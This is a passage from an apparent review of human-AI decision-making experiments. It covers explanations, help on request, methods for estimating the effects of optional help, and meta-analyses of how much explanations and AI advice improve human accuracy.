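| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 43% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 71% |
| Chatbot with preset questions | 67% | 89% | 60% | 77% |
| Chatbot that commented on features | 64% | 85% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 89% |

All four ways of exploring explanations made people significantly more likely to accept wrong advice. Only the chatbot with preset questions also made them significantly more likely to accept right advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The average session lasted 22 minutes with the recommendation only and 62 minutes with the GPT-4 chatbot.

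He et al. suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The illusion would fit their finding that people with the GPT-4 chatbot were worst at identifying the features that mattered for the AI's output, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The exact switch rates need some caution. The recommendation-only group's overall switch rate was 31%, which is lower than both of its rates in the table. That would be impossible if all three figures covered the same people and cases. Each participant had only about three wrong recommendations, so some probably had no relevant disagreements, and the averages may handle those people differently.

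People using the chatbots had to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation before they could move on, although they learned of this rule only if they tried to skip ahead. The rule makes the comparison with the recommendation-only group more informative because it ensures that the chatbot groups saw explanations. But the results describe people who could choose which explanations to see but had to see some. No group received a fixed explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having a choice made a difference.

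### Help on request and help after a pause

Some systems offer help when a person stops working, without waiting for a request. Luo and colleagues compared this with help on request in a study of 66 people, 22 in each of three groups. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and by five cents for each move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus, so they had a reason to ask for help only when it was worth the price.

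The button group chose when to ask and how many moves to request. The timer group chose in advance how long they could be idle before the AI intervened and how many moves it would then make. The third group had no help.

| | Button | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in which people got help | 77 of 110 | 75 of 109 |
| AI moves in those puzzles | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Pause before help began | 4.7 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

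The two groups with help performed about equally well, but the groups were so small that the researchers could reliably detect only large differences. People with the timer had more positive views of the AI, perhaps because they liked not having to interrupt their work to ask.

In puzzles where people in the button group used help, they spent an average of about $1.21 on it. The help does not seem to have been worth the price, because the groups with help made fewer wasted moves but progressed no further through the puzzles than the group without help. The group without help also kept more of its budget, and its difference from the timer group was significant (p = 0.049). The fact that people asked for help is therefore not good evidence that it was worth having.

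The study provides less evidence about overreliance. The AI calculated the shortest solution and made the moves itself, so people could stop it but had no wrong recommendations to detect. The price per move was also the same for everyone who could request help, so the study can't show how price affected requests.

### Estimating the effect of help that people choose

The simplest remedy is to randomise who has access to the help and compare whole groups, including the people who never ask. In the invented example, a group with the button would average 89% and a group without it 84.5%. The 4.5-point difference is the effect of *offering* the explanation. A company deciding whether to add the button needs this figure, because it can't make people press the button.

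Dividing 4.5 points by the request rate of 30% gives an effect of 15 points on the cases where people asked. This assumes that the button makes no difference to the other cases, which is false if people apply what they learned from one explanation to later cases, or make less effort because they know help is available. The division also increases the margin of error, so 3 points would become 10.

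The effect a study estimates depends on what the comparison group gets. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* compared on-demand visual explanations with a baseline version and found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction. Kokje and colleagues' first two experiments compared help on request with help shown by default. Such comparisons estimate the effect of making help optional, not the effect of the help itself. In the invented example, showing the explanation on every case would also give 89% if it did no harm on the easy ones. The two groups would then be equal, even though the explanation adds 15 points where people need it. A third group with no explanation would make that benefit measurable.

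Researchers can also offer everyone the button but randomise its cost or prominence. Suppose the explanation adds 25 points to accuracy on the ten hardest cases and 10 points on the other 20 hard ones, which still averages 15. With a free button, people request it on all 30. With a small fee, they request it only on the ten hardest. Accuracy is 89% with the free button and 87% with the fee, so 20 extra requests per 100 cases produce two extra correct answers, a gain of 10 points per extra request.

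This 10-point estimate is lower than the 15 points from the comparison of access, but both are correct. The 10 points apply only to cases where the fee changed the decision to ask, and a designer needs that estimate before making a button more visible. The method is valid only if the fee affects accuracy solely through requests. A fee could also make people think harder, so changing the button's size or position may be safer than charging money.

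A more direct method is to refuse some requests at random. Suppose the button opens the explanation for half of the requested cases and shows a message that none is available for the rest. The invented participant will then score 75% with the explanation and 60% without it. The 15-point difference is the effect on requested cases, and no division is needed. However, people may ask less often after a few refusals, so refusals should probably be rare.

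Researchers can record people's confidence before they can ask for help, which doesn't require randomisation. They can then compare cases in which people asked with cases in which they were equally unsure but didn't ask. This comparison estimates the effect of the help only if nothing else that affects accuracy, such as carefulness, influences who asks. It also requires some cases in which people were unsure but didn't ask, and the invented participant provides none. Kokje and colleagues' third experiment measured confidence only after people had seen the advice and responded to it, so those ratings can't be used for this comparison.

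Confidence ratings are more useful when combined with randomised access. If the groups with and without access both rate their confidence before any button appears, researchers can estimate separately how much the offer helps when people are unsure and when they are confident. The rating may itself prompt people to notice their doubts and ask for help. Researchers can check for this by requesting the rating on a random share of cases and comparing how often people ask for help with and without it.

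## Reviews and meta-analyses that pool studies with different structures

Experiments have had mixed results on whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps people, and many of them are small. Pooling studies should average out some of the chance variation. Some reviewers have counted how often researchers use each structure, and others have pooled the effects of AI help on performance, but the two large meta-analyses below don't separate the structures.

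### How common each structure is

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* provides the fullest count. The review searched five databases for work from 2013 to June 2023, screened 3,412 papers and kept those in which people completed a whole decision task with an AI's help. For each paper, it recorded who did what and in which order, such as "AI predicts" or "user requests". It then grouped these sequences into patterns, so a paper that tested two procedures could count twice.

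About 51% of the sequences were one-stage, 21% were two-stage and 19% involved a request. These categories overlap, because participants in ten of the 67 one-stage sequences also chose when to see the AI's output. Those ten fit the definition of an on-demand design better, and without them the one-stage share falls to 44%.

The mix also varies greatly by task. One-stage sequences outnumbered two-stage ones by 21 to two in generic tasks (simple ones, often borrowed from AI benchmarks) and by 14 to four in healthcare. Artificial tasks, which researchers invent for an experiment, had seven one-stage and eight two-stage sequences. The tasks could therefore be the cause of a difference in results between one-stage and two-stage studies.

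In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed work from 2018 to 2021, mainly from conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing. They classified studies by what the AI system offered, such as predictions, explanations or a particular workflow, but did not code the order of events in every trial.

| | *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* | Lai and colleagues |
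|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013 to June 2023 | 2018 to 2021 |
| Unit counted | 131 sequences from 105 articles | over 80 papers (the abstract says over 100) |
| One-stage | 67 | called typical, but not counted |
| Two-stage | 28 | 7 |
| On-demand | 25 | 1 |

The count of seven studies in which people predict first is almost certainly too low. Lai and colleagues' survey covers Green and Chen's experiment, which had a two-stage condition, but leaves it off this list. The list probably includes only papers where the survey's researchers considered the first answer a feature of interest. The on-demand category contains one paper, the meal-photograph experiment, and covers only requests for the AI's prediction. The survey lists interactive explanations separately.

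*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 conference version of the survey covered 124 studies. Both reviews found a much smaller share of two-stage studies than Raees and Papangelis did, because Raees and Papangelis looked only at studies of appropriate reliance.

### How much explanations add to accuracy

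In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study compared separate groups of people on how often they made the right choice in a classification task. Haag expressed each result as a *standardised mean difference*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

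People who saw an AI's output with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who saw the output alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a random participant with explanations would beat a random participant who saw only the output about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles (Schemmer et al., 2022) found a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant.

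Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Researchers often described poorly how they had assigned people to groups, and they often excluded many participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Studies | Gain from explanations over AI output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
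| High | 4 | 0.28 |

(The number of studies covers the whole meta-analysis, and some of them may not have made this comparison.)

The differences between the three levels were significant (p = 0.02), and without the high-risk studies the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag reports the effect in the middle row as significant (p = 0.02), but the published confidence interval appears to run from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. The interval in the top row reaches 0.14, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

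Risk of bias had no such link with the gain over working without help. Studies with a low risk of bias showed a larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), but the difference was not significant. This makes sense if most of the gain comes from the AI's answer. Methodological flaws can easily create or hide a difference of 0.1, but they matter less when the real effect is several times larger.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

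In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether a person with an AI does better than whichever of the two is better alone. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

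The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface for several tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
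| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, the average effect for decision tasks (−0.27 in their data) could get worse as AI improves, because AI will be better than people at more of the tasks researchers choose.

AI explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on them. The evidence is too weak to support this suggestion, because the experiments with explanations also differ from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's comparison is a better test of the effect of explanations because the groups with and without them come from the same study.

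### Neither meta-analysis tested timing

Neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues report testing whether having people answer before seeing the AI's output changed the results. Haag divided the studies only by risk of bias and type of explanation. The factors that Vaccaro and colleagues report testing include the type of task, the type of AI, the participants and the division of labour. Their "experimental design" factor presumably separates between-subjects from within-subjects studies, rather than one-stage from two-stage studies.

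The studies pooled by Haag and by Vaccaro and colleagues probably have a mix of task structures. Haag's references include experiments by Wang and Yin and by Zhang and others, which Lai and colleagues list among the seven two-stage papers. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but this is true of all three structures.

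Berger and colleagues coded Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers for whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only ten of the papers had conditions with such feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations without feedback, it did worse (−0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). The original analysis had averaged these conditions together, which hid the difference, and found no effect of explanations.

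Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive. The first figure is based on 24 effects, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Green and Chen did vary it in a 2019 experiment, which was too early to be included in this meta-analysis, and their participants' scores fell with feedback. But the feedback was very noisy, because a low-risk borrower can still default, and Berger and colleagues expect noisy feedback to help less.

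### What an average can hide

Averaging can hide opposite effects. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, explanations were associated with lower trust in the one-stage design and higher trust in the two-stage design, so the average difference across all participants was about −0.01 points. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that explanations don't affect trust.

Something similar could lie behind Haag's 0.09. Suppose the pooled studies contain one-stage and two-stage designs in the proportions found by *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, 67 to 28. All of these invented combinations would give the same pooled result:

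| Effect of explanations in one-stage studies | In two-stage studies | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.09 |

The amount of disagreement between studies gives a partial check. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between effects reflects real differences rather than chance, which is consistent with any of these rows. Removing five unusual estimates reduces that share to 15%, which makes the last row less likely, but removing outliers always makes the remaining studies look more consistent.

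Both meta-analyses pooled overall performance, which can stay the same even when people respond differently to the AI's mistakes. In the meal-photograph experiment, cognitive forcing helped only when the AI was wrong, so a meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show almost no effect.

Pooling overreliance directly would create another problem, because studies define it differently. Only studies that collect initial answers can exclude cases where a person made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. If two-stage studies excluded these cases and one-stage studies counted them, the two-stage design would seem to reduce overreliance even if people behaved identically in both.

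Some individual studies' claims of overreliance may also be unsound, and pooling the studies would not fix this. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if they give participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Of the 39 studies they checked that claimed to find biased behaviour, only ten met this standard.

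Differences in baseline are easier to miss. "People alone" can mean a separate control group, the same people in another session or their initial answers in a two-stage trial. Using initial answers can understate the AI's benefit if people have learned from it on earlier cases, as in Green and Chen's study, or overstate it if people put in less effort because they know help is coming. Haag avoided most of these problems by excluding studies in which the same people worked both with and without help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gain over people alone differed by experimental design (p = 0.029), so the choice of baseline may well have affected their pooled estimate of 0.64.

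The sign of the result can depend on whether the human-AI combination is compared with people alone or with the AI alone. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the combination was four points less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs the comparison with people alone, while a company deciding whether to automate a task needs the comparison with the AI alone.

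### The case for pooling anyway

A defender of pooling can reply that studies don't have to be identical to be averaged. Both meta-analyses use models that assume the true effect varies from study to study, and they estimate its average. Haag's 0.09 is a better estimate of how much explanations have typically added to accuracy in published experiments than the result of any single experiment in this field, most of which are too small to detect an effect of that size.

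The reply is stronger for Haag's comparison than for some others, because the groups with and without explanations normally follow the same procedure within a study. Pooling one-stage and two-stage studies therefore doesn't distort the average effect of explanations in those studies, but it hides any difference between the structures in how much explanations help.

But the average describes the study designs that researchers chose, which may not resemble the situation a designer has in mind. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 articles and found that most tasks required people to weigh a small or moderate number of pieces of information. Explanations might be more useful in tasks that involve long medical records or legal files.

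A rough calculation from Haag's published figures suggests that the true effect of explanations in a new study could plausibly lie between about −0.35 and 0.5, or between −0.1 and 0.3 without the five unusual estimates. The confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16 describes only the uncertainty about the average effect, so it is far too narrow for a designer to use as a prediction for a particular setting.

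Researchers could learn more from existing studies by coding the timing of advice, as Berger and colleagues did with feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues have made their data public, so this would mostly take careful reading. The studies being compared would still differ in other ways, and adjusting for task type would work only where both structures are reasonably common. Generic tasks, for example, have 21 one-stage sequences and only 2 two-stage ones, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.
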